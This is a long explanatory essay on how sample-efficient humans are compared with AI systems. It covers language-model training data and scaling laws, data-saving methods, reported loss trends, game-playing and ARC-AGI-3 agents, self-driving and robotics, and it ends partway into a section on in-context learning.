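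When researchers control what people know, people also do not seem to have an exceptional learning rule. In experiments with bags of poker chips, they need two or three times as many chips as an ideal learner to become equally confident. In experiments with moving dots, their learning efficiency stays below 18%. A computer can do the updating in both tasks almost perfectly.

The best evidence that humans have a better learning rule than models comes from skills that both learn after a broad education. *The data black hole at the center of AI* points out that an educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn a new programming language, while developers employ hundreds of experts to produce examples and scoring guides for each skill they want a model to have. The model has already read far more than any person, so a lack of general knowledge is unlikely to explain the difference.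 But developers want the best performance they can get and have little reason to limit the number of examples, so the number they use is a poor measure of the minimum a model needs. Trained models can also pick up some new tasks from a few examples through in-context learning.

Prior knowledge therefore probably explains most of people's lead over networks that learn simple games from scratch. It explains less of their lead over large trained models, which is more likely due to how those models update their parameters. Nobody has yet given a network a child's experience and then compared how it and people learn a new skill, so how much each factor contributes remains a judgement.

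## How much text language models need, and how far compute can replace it

*The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person takes in 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, assuming about 2,000 words an hour. Other counts are lower. Recordings of families suggest that young children hear a few million words a year from adults, which would add up to tens of millions by age 12. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on about as much language as a child receives, puts the total at roughly 100 million words by age 13.

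Language models train on far more than the 100 to 200 million words a person takes in growing up. The open models Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 each trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion. These corpora are between 75,000 and 400,000 times as large as a person's. A corpus of 50 trillion tokens, a plausible size for a leading model, would be 250,000 times what a person takes in by adulthood.

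### What the extra text buys

These ratios exaggerate the difference in sample efficiency because people and models do not reach the same level of ability. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse than even fairly small models at guessing the next token of web text. A large model has also learned more medicine, law, history and programming, in more languages, than anyone could in a lifetime.

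Nobody has measured how many more facts language models store than people remember, but a rough estimate is possible. Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986, from experiments on learning and forgetting, that an adult remembers about a billion bits. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found in 2024 that language models can store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A model with five trillion parameters could therefore hold about ten trillion bits, or about 10,000 times Landauer's estimate for a person.

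If the model filled that capacity from 50 trillion tokens, it would keep 0.2 bits per token. A person who keeps a billion bits from 200 million words keeps five bits per word, only 25 times as many. If the model filled a tenth of its capacity, the ratio would be 250. Both ratios overstate people's advantage, because Landauer's billion bits include faces, places and tunes that nobody learned from words. They also cover only memory for facts, and a learner can remember a great deal but reason poorly.

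Developers have had little reason to economise on text. Web pages are cheap, and a small model trained on a huge corpus costs less to run than a large model with the same loss. Developers therefore use as much text as is convenient, which may be much more than the model needs.

### Models trained on a child's share of words

A model trained on only as many words as a child hears learns much of a language's grammar but little about the world. Yian Zhang and colleagues found in 2021 that 10 million to 100 million words were enough for a model to learn most of the grammatical and semantic features they tested, but that common-sense knowledge took far more text.

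Entrants in the BabyLM Challenge train models on corpora of the same two sizes, drawn partly from transcribed speech and children's books. The organisers reported in 2023 that on the challenge's tests, many of which concern grammar, the winning models had outperformed some models trained on trillions of words. The 2024 winner was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words, so it got more varied practice from each sentence. Ordering the training text from easy to hard has mostly brought little benefit. Images have not helped much so far either, since no 2024 entry that used them beat the organisers' baseline.

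The organisers also found that an entry's score in 2024 depended strongly on how much computation its training used. Entrants were partly making up for the small corpus by training on it many times, so the organisers limited training to ten passes through the corpus for the 2025 challenge.

The competition weakens the claim that models need trillions of tokens to learn language in the narrow sense. It doesn't show that they learn as well as children. A 13-year-old can also hold a long conversation and explain why a joke is funny, which none of these small models can do reliably.

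### A formula for the loss

Developers judge pretraining by the model's loss on text it has not seen, usually calculated with natural logarithms instead of base 2. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example of a model that reads "I really like" and has to predict "chocolate". The loss is 0.69 if the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if it gave 1%. The average loss over all the tokens in a test set is called the cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity.

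The best-known scaling law comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained over 400 models and published the results in 2022. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after the largest model in the study:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers fit to the results. As *Algorithmic progress in language models* explains, E is the irreducible loss of the dataset, and the other two terms are the errors from having a finite model and finite data. Even a perfect model would have a loss of E, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will say next.

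The exponents a and b determine how fast the errors shrink. Hoffmann and colleagues reported a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data in 2024, found that the original fit was poor, and obtained a = 0.348 and b = 0.366 instead. With the corrected b, ten times as much text cuts the data term by 57%, and a hundred times as much by 81%.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives it a loss of 1.97, made up of 1.82 that no model could avoid, 0.08 from its limited size and 0.08 from its limited data (the parts sum to 1.98 because of rounding).

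### How much text an infinitely large model would save

A larger model needs less text to reach the same loss. The brain has about 20 times as many synapses (connections between neurons) as the largest models have parameters, so someone might hope that models will become as sample-efficient as people once they are as large as the brain.

The formula gives a limit to what size alone can do. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D. A compute-optimal model is one whose developer has split a fixed budget between parameters and tokens so as to minimise the loss. At that point, a slightly larger model trained on slightly less text does no better, which requires

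a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The size term is therefore b/a times the data term, and the two together come to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. An infinitely large model has no size term. It reaches the same loss with a smaller number of tokens D′, at which its data term alone is as large as the original two:

B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

The maximum saving is a factor of 8.5 with the 2022 exponents and about 7 with the corrected ones. It is the same for small and large training runs because the amount of computation cancels out.

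*The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, makes this argument using a factor rounded to ten. It says that people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than current models, so making the models larger cannot close the gap, and people must be "on a different scaling curve altogether".

However, the limit applies only if the starting model is compute-optimal, and many models in use are not. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) says that developers make leading models smaller so that they are cheaper to run, and train them on up to 100 times the compute-optimal amount of text. Much of that text makes up for the lack of parameters, so a larger model could do without it.

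| Starting model | Exponents | Saving if 20 times larger | Saving if infinitely large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal | 2022 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| Compute-optimal | Corrected | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| Trained on 100 times the optimal number of tokens | 2022 | 45 | 140 |
| Trained on 100 times the optimal number of tokens | Corrected | 68 | 180 |

A model 20 times larger would match the brain's 100 trillion synapses, if one synapse counts as one parameter. Even from the most favourable starting point in the table, making the model infinitely large would only reduce the text it needs from 50 trillion tokens to about 280 billion, which is 1,400 times what a person takes in. Patel's conclusion therefore still holds after the correction, as long as the formula is accurate.

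A more serious objection is that the formula describes only one way of training. Hoffmann and colleagues trained their models with the usual settings and showed them almost every text only once, which makes sense when text is plentiful. Other ways of training can have different constants or a different curve. Patel might reply that this is what he means by a different scaling curve, but then the disagreement is about how hard such a curve is to find. If developers can reach one by adjusting familiar methods and using more computation, the human lead is weak evidence that they lack a fundamental idea.

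### Going over the same text again

The simplest way to get more out of a text is to train on it more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training for up to four passes through a corpus lowered the loss almost as much as training on the same amount of fresh text. After that, repetition helps less and less, and eventually the model overfits, which means it memorises accidental details of its training text and gets worse at predicting text it hasn't seen.

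In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked what a developer should do with limited text and unlimited computation. They expect this situation to become common, because the supply of web text grows about 3% a year while the computation spent on pretraining grows fourfold. In their main experiments, they trained every model on the same 200 million tokens of web text, about as much language as a person encounters by adulthood.

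With standard settings, more computation soon stopped helping. Too many passes over the text made the loss rise, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Kim and colleagues fixed this with much stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter then stays large only if the text repeatedly reinforces it, and most accidental details do not recur often enough to do that. The largest models needed a weight decay of 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1.

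The loss then fell steadily as the models grew, and followed the formula

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions of parameters. The exponent for model size is three times Chinchilla's, so the benefit of size runs out much sooner. At 1.4 billion parameters, the loss is already within 0.04 of the limit of 3.43. Chinchilla's exponents evidently depend on how the models were trained, and are no law of nature.

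Kim and colleagues got below that limit with ensembles. They trained several models of 300 million parameters on the same text, each with its own random starting weights and document order, and averaged the models' predictions. An ensemble of three did better than a single model of any size could. The fitted limit for a very large ensemble was 3.34, and it fell to 3.27 when each model trained for longer with weaker weight decay.

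Several networks can together learn more than one large network from the same text. Kim and colleagues cite Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation that data often contain several clues to the right answer, and that a single network tends to rely on whichever clue it learns first. Networks with different starting weights learn different clues, so averaging their outputs uses more of the information. Each network can even overfit somewhat, because the networks' errors differ and partly cancel out.

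The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach the same loss as a large ensemble of large models, however much computation it used. That recipe already included repetition and the best choice of model size, so the factor of five comes on top of those savings. The figure is an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large models, but a developer would not have to run anything so big. Kim and colleagues trained a single model of 300 million parameters to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit.

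Kim and colleagues also tested the method on models that had finished ordinary pretraining and were continuing to train on mathematical text. An ensemble trained repeatedly on the same 4 billion tokens beat a model trained on all 73 billion, which they report as a 17.5-fold reduction in data. This result is the more encouraging one for developers who want to teach a trained model a new subject. But the comparison model used settings that an earlier team had chosen with all 73 billion tokens available, so some of the reduction may come from better tuning.

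### Making new text from old

Computation can also produce new training text. In synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, a method from Zitong Yang and colleagues (2025), the developer searches the corpus for pairs of documents on similar subjects and trains a model to write the second document of each pair when given the first. The model then writes new companions for documents in the corpus, and the developer mixes these into the training text.

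A model cannot create information about the world by rewriting what it has read, so any benefit from rewriting must come from information that ordinary training misses. Standard pretraining mostly treats documents as unrelated. But two articles about the same court case share an underlying subject, and a model must work out what that subject is to write one article from the other. The new documents it writes then present the subject from a different angle or in a different genre.

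Yang and colleagues trained models with three billion and six billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens. They compared each with one model trained on repetitions of the same text and another trained on 20 times as much distinct text. Their method gave up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that the extra text gave. If accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of text, a 60% share is equivalent to having about six times as much distinct text (20^0.6).

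Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, trained models on sequences generated by cellular automata, which contain no language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that update at each step according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. Each sequence used a different rule, given by a small neural network with random weights. To predict how a grid will continue, a model has to infer the hidden rule from the steps it has seen. Lee and colleagues kept only sequences that a file-compression program could shrink by a moderate amount, which excluded trivial patterns and pure noise.

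After about 160 million tokens of automaton data, the models were trained on ordinary text, mathematics or code. They reached a given loss 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than models that started from random weights, and their final perplexity was up to 6% lower. The automata even helped more than a similar warm-up on 1.6 billion tokens of web text. Most of the benefit disappeared when Lee and colleagues reset the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate each token to earlier ones. The models had apparently acquired a general ability to infer rules from earlier tokens. The automata gave them this useful prior without any human text, much as McCoy and Griffiths used artificial languages to give their network a prior.

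Reinforcement learning also uses computation to produce training data. Patel describes it as a way of generating synthetic text, because the model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task and learns from the best of them. It works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. The model must also succeed occasionally from the start, which is one reason developers pay experts for so many worked examples.

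### How much of the gap these methods could close

No one has combined all these savings in one large training run, but we can make a generous estimate of the total. For a compute-optimal model that reads each text once, infinite size would reduce the text needed by a factor of 7, repetition by about 4, and regularisation with ensembles by about 5. If these savings multiplied fully, they would reduce the text needed by a factor of about 150 and shrink the gap from 250,000 to roughly 1,700. For a model trained on 100 times the optimal amount of text, infinite size would save a factor of 180 instead of 7, leaving a gap of about 70.

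The true remaining gap is probably larger, because the savings overlap and both calculations extrapolate formulas far beyond the experiments behind them. But this gap still compares a person with a model that has learned thousands of times as many facts. The raw ratio of words is therefore poor evidence that people learn language by a vastly better method. For the same knowledge and skill, a 10-fold or 100-fold gap would fit these numbers as well as a 1,000-fold gap.

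It is also debatable whether such methods make a machine more like a human learner. A developer who is short of text can reduce the real data needed by making 16 passes over each document and training eight networks on it. A person also goes over memories, but has to fit this into the same limited waking and sleeping hours as everything else. For forecasting what machines will be able to do, this difference matters only because of the extra computation required.

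### Better text or better learners

Language models now need much less training computation to reach a given level of performance, mostly because their training text has improved. Patel and Han took the publicly known training recipe and the best public corpus from each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models with different combinations of the two. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were nearly independent.

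These factors measure savings in computation. A compute-optimal developer spreads such savings about equally over parameters and tokens, so the number of tokens needed fell by roughly the square root of each factor, which is 3.5 for better text and 1.9 for better models. Only the gain from better models is an improvement in the learner's own sample efficiency, and it is small for six years of work.

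Patel and Han warn that the result may not carry over to large models, which have room for mediocre text as well as good text. When filtering leaves so little text that the model needs dozens of passes over it, a larger and less selective corpus works better. They also point out that much research on models aimed instead to keep ever larger training runs from failing. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* agrees that better data may account for most software progress, but calls the existing estimates "incredibly uncertain". Relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind these estimates could change them by nearly a factor of ten.

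### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

Pretraining has improved much faster since then, at least at OpenAI. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published its models' losses after pretraining, going back to GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). The test set is code from OpenAI's own codebase that the company kept out of training. Pachocki wants developers to use loss as a shared measure of progress.

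According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that the models assigned the correct next token a geometric mean probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Under the scaling law we would expect the decline to slow, because each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of parameters and text than the one before.

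The break looks sharper because loss had fallen unusually slowly before it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from reinforcement learning and other later training, which this measure leaves out.

A forum commenter in *gw's Shortform* (2026) attributes the steep line to OpenAI's failure to scale up its pretraining for two years. On this account, once OpenAI solved the problems in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and then use computing power that was already available. The commenter considers this the leading explanation, not an established fact. If it is right, the steep line partly reflects catching up and will flatten.

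Part of the pattern could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change OpenAI made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how it splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could hide some progress after GPT-4, but it could not by itself produce a sudden fall in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an illusion.

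A second company, Anthropic, followed in December with its own loss curve, which also falls over time (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

We cannot tell from OpenAI's curve alone whether its models now learn more from each token, because the curve plots loss against dates. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training computation. To measure sample efficiency, we would need to plot loss against the number of distinct tokens in the training text.

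If the corrected Chinchilla exponents apply to OpenAI's code, the tokens and computation needed to reduce the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 depend heavily on the code's irreducible loss. If the irreducible loss is 0.3, the reduction takes about twice as many tokens and five times as much computation. If it is 0.6, the reduction takes six times as many tokens and 41 times as much computation. Either increase would explain the lower loss without any gain in sample efficiency, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much text or computation the newer models used.

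But newly written web pages cannot have supplied that much text, because most of the fall happened within 2026 and the amount of text on the web grows by only a few percent a year. OpenAI must have drawn on sources it had not used before, generated training text itself, enlarged its models, or found ways to learn more from the same text. By the end of 2026, a shortage of new web text had not stopped pretraining from improving.

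## Learning by acting in games, on the road and with robots

In pretraining, a language model learns from text that people have already written, but a program that learns by acting has to produce its own data. Each sample is an action and its result. Samples from a video game are quick and cheap to collect because a computer can run thousands of copies of the game at once. With a car or a robot, they are slow and expensive to collect, and a bad action can break something.

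Early game-playing programs relied on samples that were easy to generate. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest league of the strategy game StarCraft II. According to an essay on the LessWrong forum, AlphaStar first learned to imitate 971,000 human games, or about 18 years of play. It then played against versions of itself for roughly 13,300 game-years, an estimate based on the published speed and length of its training. A person can become competitive in well under a year.

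### How a world model saves experience

An agent needs much less real experience if it learns a world model and practises inside it. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the most sample-efficient agents of this kind.

The agent starts by playing, and stores every screen, action and reward. One neural network condenses each screen into a list of numbers, called the state. Another network, G, learns to predict what an action will do:

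(next state, reward) = G(state, action)

Rewards may be rare, but every action has a result, so the agent can learn something about the game even when it scores nothing.

Before each real move, the agent tries out several candidate moves inside the model. In tasks with continuous actions, such as moving a robot's joints, it takes some candidates from its current habits and others from a wider range, so that it doesn't overlook unusual moves. It looks a few steps ahead, drops the weaker candidates and spends its remaining computation on the rest. The estimated value of an imagined path of H steps is

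value = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ^H × V(final state)

where each r is a predicted reward, γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and V is a third network's estimate of the rewards still to come. The agent makes the move that looks best, then trains itself to choose such moves without a search.

The agent also re-analyses its old experience. Suppose in an early game it stood next to a key, ignored it and died. The stored record suggests the position was worthless. Once the agent has learned that keys open doors, it can plan again from the old screen and discover that the position was valuable, without having to go back to it in the game.

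Errors limit how far ahead this kind of practice can usefully go. If each predicted step has a 99% chance of being right, 15 steps in a row have only an 86% chance of all being right. Wang and colleagues suspect that 15 steps, the number used by another agent, DreamerV3, may be too many.

### Atari and Minecraft

The Atari 100k test allows an agent 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 video games. A score of 0 matches random play and 1 matches a human tester. According to the LessWrong essay, EfficientZero V2 reached a median of 1.29 and a mean of 2.43. The tester had also practised each game for about two hours, so the agent did better on the typical game with a similar amount of practice, even though its networks started with random weights.

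The agent beat the tester on 15 of the 26 games. It was far behind on games that need long exploration, such as Private Eye, in which a detective searches a city for clues. A world model does little to help an agent find a reward it has never come across. People can guess that a clue or a key matters, and they lose much of their advantage when experimenters remove such cues. Agent57, a DeepMind program from 2020, overcame this problem by rewarding itself for reaching unfamiliar situations. It beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in a larger Atari collection, but it needed billions of frames of play.

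Getting a diamond in the building game Minecraft takes thousands of actions in the right order. DreamerV3 was the first program to do it without human demonstrations. Its successor, Dreamer 4 (2025), never played the real game during training. Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap trained its world model on 2,500 hours of recorded human play, and the agent then practised inside that model. It was the first to obtain diamonds from recordings alone, and it clearly outperformed earlier agents that had learned from 100 times as much data. The world model needed the players' key presses and mouse movements for only 100 of the 2,500 hours to learn most of what actions do, although the full 2,500 hours is still more than a year of full-time play.

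Language models can also play games, using what they learned from text. GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Developers mostly train such models on real attempts instead of imagined ones, because running code usually takes less compute and gives more accurate results than predicting what it will do. World models are most useful where real attempts are expensive.

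### Does imagined practice count?

Byrnes objects that counting only real samples leaves out most of the practice. His example is AlphaZero, a board-game program that trained on 40 million games against itself. Even if it could have learned the rules from 100 real games and simulated the rest internally, he would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how it learns. People have limited time for mental practice, but a program can simulate thousands of moves between real actions.

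A developer with plenty of chips and little robot time can ignore this objection, but it matters when judging whether the brain has a better learning rule than a neural network. For that comparison, two hours of Atari followed by a vast amount of imagined play is not equivalent to two hours of human practice.

One commenter suggests that people might also run mental simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time. Byrnes finds this implausible. Brains do replay some experience quickly. When a rat rests after running through a maze, cells in its hippocampus repeat the route many times faster than the rat ran it. But these replays come in short bursts, and nothing suggests that they add up to thousands of years of practice. The commenter also points out that people plan in large steps, such as "drive to the station", while most world models simulate one small action at a time. A person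 may therefore learn more from each imagined plan.

### Puzzles with a few examples

The ARC-AGI tests try to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the original version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, which serve as the samples. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People spend about 30 seconds on a typical puzzle in the original version and about five minutes on one in the harder version, ARC-AGI-2.

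The winning score in the yearly ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The programs see only a few examples of each rule, just as people do, but they may have trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles. For example, *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 received the grids as numbers and used the puzzles' standard colour for each number in its reasoning, without being told the colours.

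Programs that start with almost no data do worse but still solve many puzzles. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* trained a small network from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles. The network solved 44% of a public set from the original test and 7% of one from ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* used no neural network. Its program has some basic human concepts built in and searches for the simplest set of rules that fits the examples. The program scored 13% on the public ARC-AGI-2 set. In the 2026 competition, a network with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, reached 36% on the public leaderboard.

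### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is the most direct comparison of how many actions people and machines need. It consists of 135 small games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The games come without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. They contain no letters, numbers or familiar items such as door keys, and rely on ideas that the designers consider basic to human thought, such as objects, symmetry, gravity and the pursuit of goals.

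Each game has several levels, which introduce new ideas and then combine them, and later levels count for more. Random play should solve a level less than once in 10,000 tries. Only actions in the game count, so a program can compute for any length of time between them.

For the human baseline, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Each person got one attempt at a game. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. The foundation originally used the second-best player's number, but decided that it depended too much on luck.

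The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people finished each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that across all 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, and the private games are harder. All ten people who tried one public game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. A program that scores 100% has completed every level with about as few actions as the median successful player, which few people could do.

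The best model scored 0.5% when the test came out. Scores rose within months, but they depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what earlier information the model can use. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. A provider's own harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories.

| Model | Date of result | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
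|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | by December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | by December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) also reports the perfect score, the first on this test. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) warns against comparing GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because the older model used the standard harness. In July, OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6's scores just by letting it keep its reasoning and condense its history.

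The provider's harness seems fairer for comparing programs with people. A person remembers why they made their last move, so a program that has to rely on its own notes is at a disadvantage that has little to do with learning. With OpenAI's harness, GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It wrote each game's rules in its own logical shorthand and used them to track the game and plan ahead. These rules were a world model in words and symbols, built during play without any change to the model's parameters.

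Smaller systems can learn in a similar way. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an open model run on a single graphics processor without internet access. The model tested its guesses with short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed and rejected rules. It scored 76% on the competition's public leaderboard.

Large models have therefore caught up with people in the number of actions they need to learn a small, unfamiliar game, but they use far more computation. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while the people tested earned around $20 for each game they solved.

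momom2, a forum commenter who read the whole report on the benchmark, complains that its scoring prevents anyone from measuring how far machines could exceed people. A program gets no further credit for a level once it is 15% more efficient than the baseline, and it cannot score above 100% on any game. Raw action counts would be more informative. Even an ideal learner needs at least as many actions as the shortest solution for a player who already knows the rules, so that minimum limits how far machines could exceed people. One game's opening level takes fewer than five actions, which leaves almost no room for improvement. There is more room in levels where people spend many actions exploring.

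### Puzzles made for human eyes

Another criticism is that the tests reward human visual priors. A commenter on the LessWrong essay supports this by citing the 2025 paper *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, which treats the original puzzles as images to transform. People see a block of red cells as one object without trying. A language model may receive the same picture as 4,096 numbers in rows, and must first work out which numbers belong together. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, rather than planning, determines how well programs do on ARC-AGI-3.

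The foundation disagrees. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without help and 97% with a harness that researchers at Duke University developed. The grid reached the model in the same format both times, so the model could read it well enough to play that game. In another game it scored 0% with and without the harness, which could be a failure of perception or of strategy.

The criticism is more convincing when applied to people. If someone scrambled the cells of every grid in the same way, the logic of the game would not change, but most people would probably find it unplayable. People therefore need few actions partly because the designers chose games that suit human eyes. That choice makes the machines' recent results more impressive, and it makes the human baseline a poor guide to how efficiently people learn rules they cannot see.

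### Learning to drive

A teenager can learn to drive with 20 to 30 hours of practice, or 600 to 900 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles on public roads, more than 200,000 times the teenager's distance. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software, more than 10 million times the teenager's distance.

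These ratios exaggerate how much data the software needs. The totals include miles that cars drove with software that already worked, and the companies don't have to train on every mile. The teenager has also spent about 93,000 waking hours watching things move. If we count those hours and assume the same average speed, Waymo's cars have about 70 times as much experience as the teenager, and Tesla's about 3,600 times as much. *The data black hole at the center of AI* puts the remaining gap at a factor of at least 1,000 to 10,000.

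Byrnes accepts that childhood experience should count, but argues it cannot explain the whole gap. If it did, a company could let a general learning program spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. This would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done, so he thinks someone would already have done it if a suitable algorithm existed.

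The essay's author replies that such a program might be too big for a car's computer. The author gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, perhaps with a few familiar improvements to its training. If that means driving around the clock, it is about 17,500 hours, which is roughly 600 to 900 times a teenager's driving practice but less than a fifth of a teenager's waking life. The results on ARC-AGI-3 somewhat weaken Byrnes's argument, because they show that a broadly trained model can learn an unfamiliar task quickly. But a model playing those games can stop to think between moves, which it couldn't do in traffic.

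The size of the network probably explains some of the gap. One of Tesla's recent car computers has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each. The brain has about 3,000 times as many synapses. If driving followed the same scaling law as text, an unlimited increase in size would cut the data needed by a factor of 7 to 180. The reduction could be larger for a network too small to benefit from more data. But developers can train a large network in a data centre and then train a small one to imitate it, so the car computer's memory limits how well the car can drive more than how efficiently developers can use data from real driving.

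Waymo and Tesla already train their software inside world models, so a lack of simulated practice is not the problem. Waymo's world model generates realistic camera and laser-scanner readings, and Waymo's software has driven billions of simulated miles.

Reliability explains many of the real miles. American drivers have about 1.2 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. If a driverless car had the same rate r, the probability that it would cover m miles without one is

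P(no fatal accident) = e^(−r × m)

This probability falls to 5% at about 250 million miles, so even a perfect driver would have to drive that far without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it was safer than people by this measure. Better learning would not shorten the test, although a company can compare rates of minor crashes with far fewer miles.

A teenager gets a licence without meeting such a standard, and new drivers crash far more often than experienced ones. Rare hazards also require more data if the software has to learn each one from examples. Something that happens once in 10 million miles would occur about 20 times in Waymo's 200 million. Most people never encounter it in a lifetime of driving, and those who do have to rely on what they know about the world.

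### Learning with robot hands

Robots can learn a narrow task from little real experience. In 2022, Philipp Wu and colleagues used a world model from the Dreamer family to teach a four-legged robot to roll off its back, stand up and walk in one hour, with no simulator. In 2023, Tony Zhao and colleagues trained a pair of robot arms on tasks such as slotting in a battery. With about ten minutes of human demonstrations per task, the arms succeeded 80% to 90% of the time. Google DeepMind reported in June 2025 that its Gemini Robotics On-Device model, which already had broad training, could adapt to new tasks with 50 to 100 demonstrations.

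Learning to handle varied objects and tasks takes much more data. Wang and colleagues mention a controller that needed nearly 100 million interactions to learn to turn objects of many different shapes using camera images. *The data black hole at the center of AI* says that even millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work, while a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours.

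This comparison favours the person, who already knows what a cup is and how to pick one up, and only has to learn how the controls move the arm. But the same arm becomes far more capable when a person controls it, which suggests that poor hardware isn't the main obstacle. A robot that has seen 50 demonstrations of folding one shirt may fail with a different shirt or in different light. To compare its sample efficiency with a person's, we would need to count how many demonstrations each needs before it can fold almost any shirt on almost any table.

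## How well trained models infer from a few examples

Training a large language model takes trillions of tokens, but the finished model can learn a new task from a handful of examples in its input, which is called in-context learning. For example, someone could invent a code for writing dates, show a model four dates in that code, and ask it to write a fifth. The model would have only those four examples and its existing knowledge to work from. A network can therefore waste most of its training data and still use new data very well afterwards, coming close to an ideal learner in the simplest cases.

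### Why training on many tasks leads to Bayesian predictions

Suppose we train a network on millions of small prediction problems. For each problem, we draw a random slope w from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. We then generate five points from the line y = w × x and add noise with a standard deviation of 5 to each y. The network gets these five points and predicts y for a new x.

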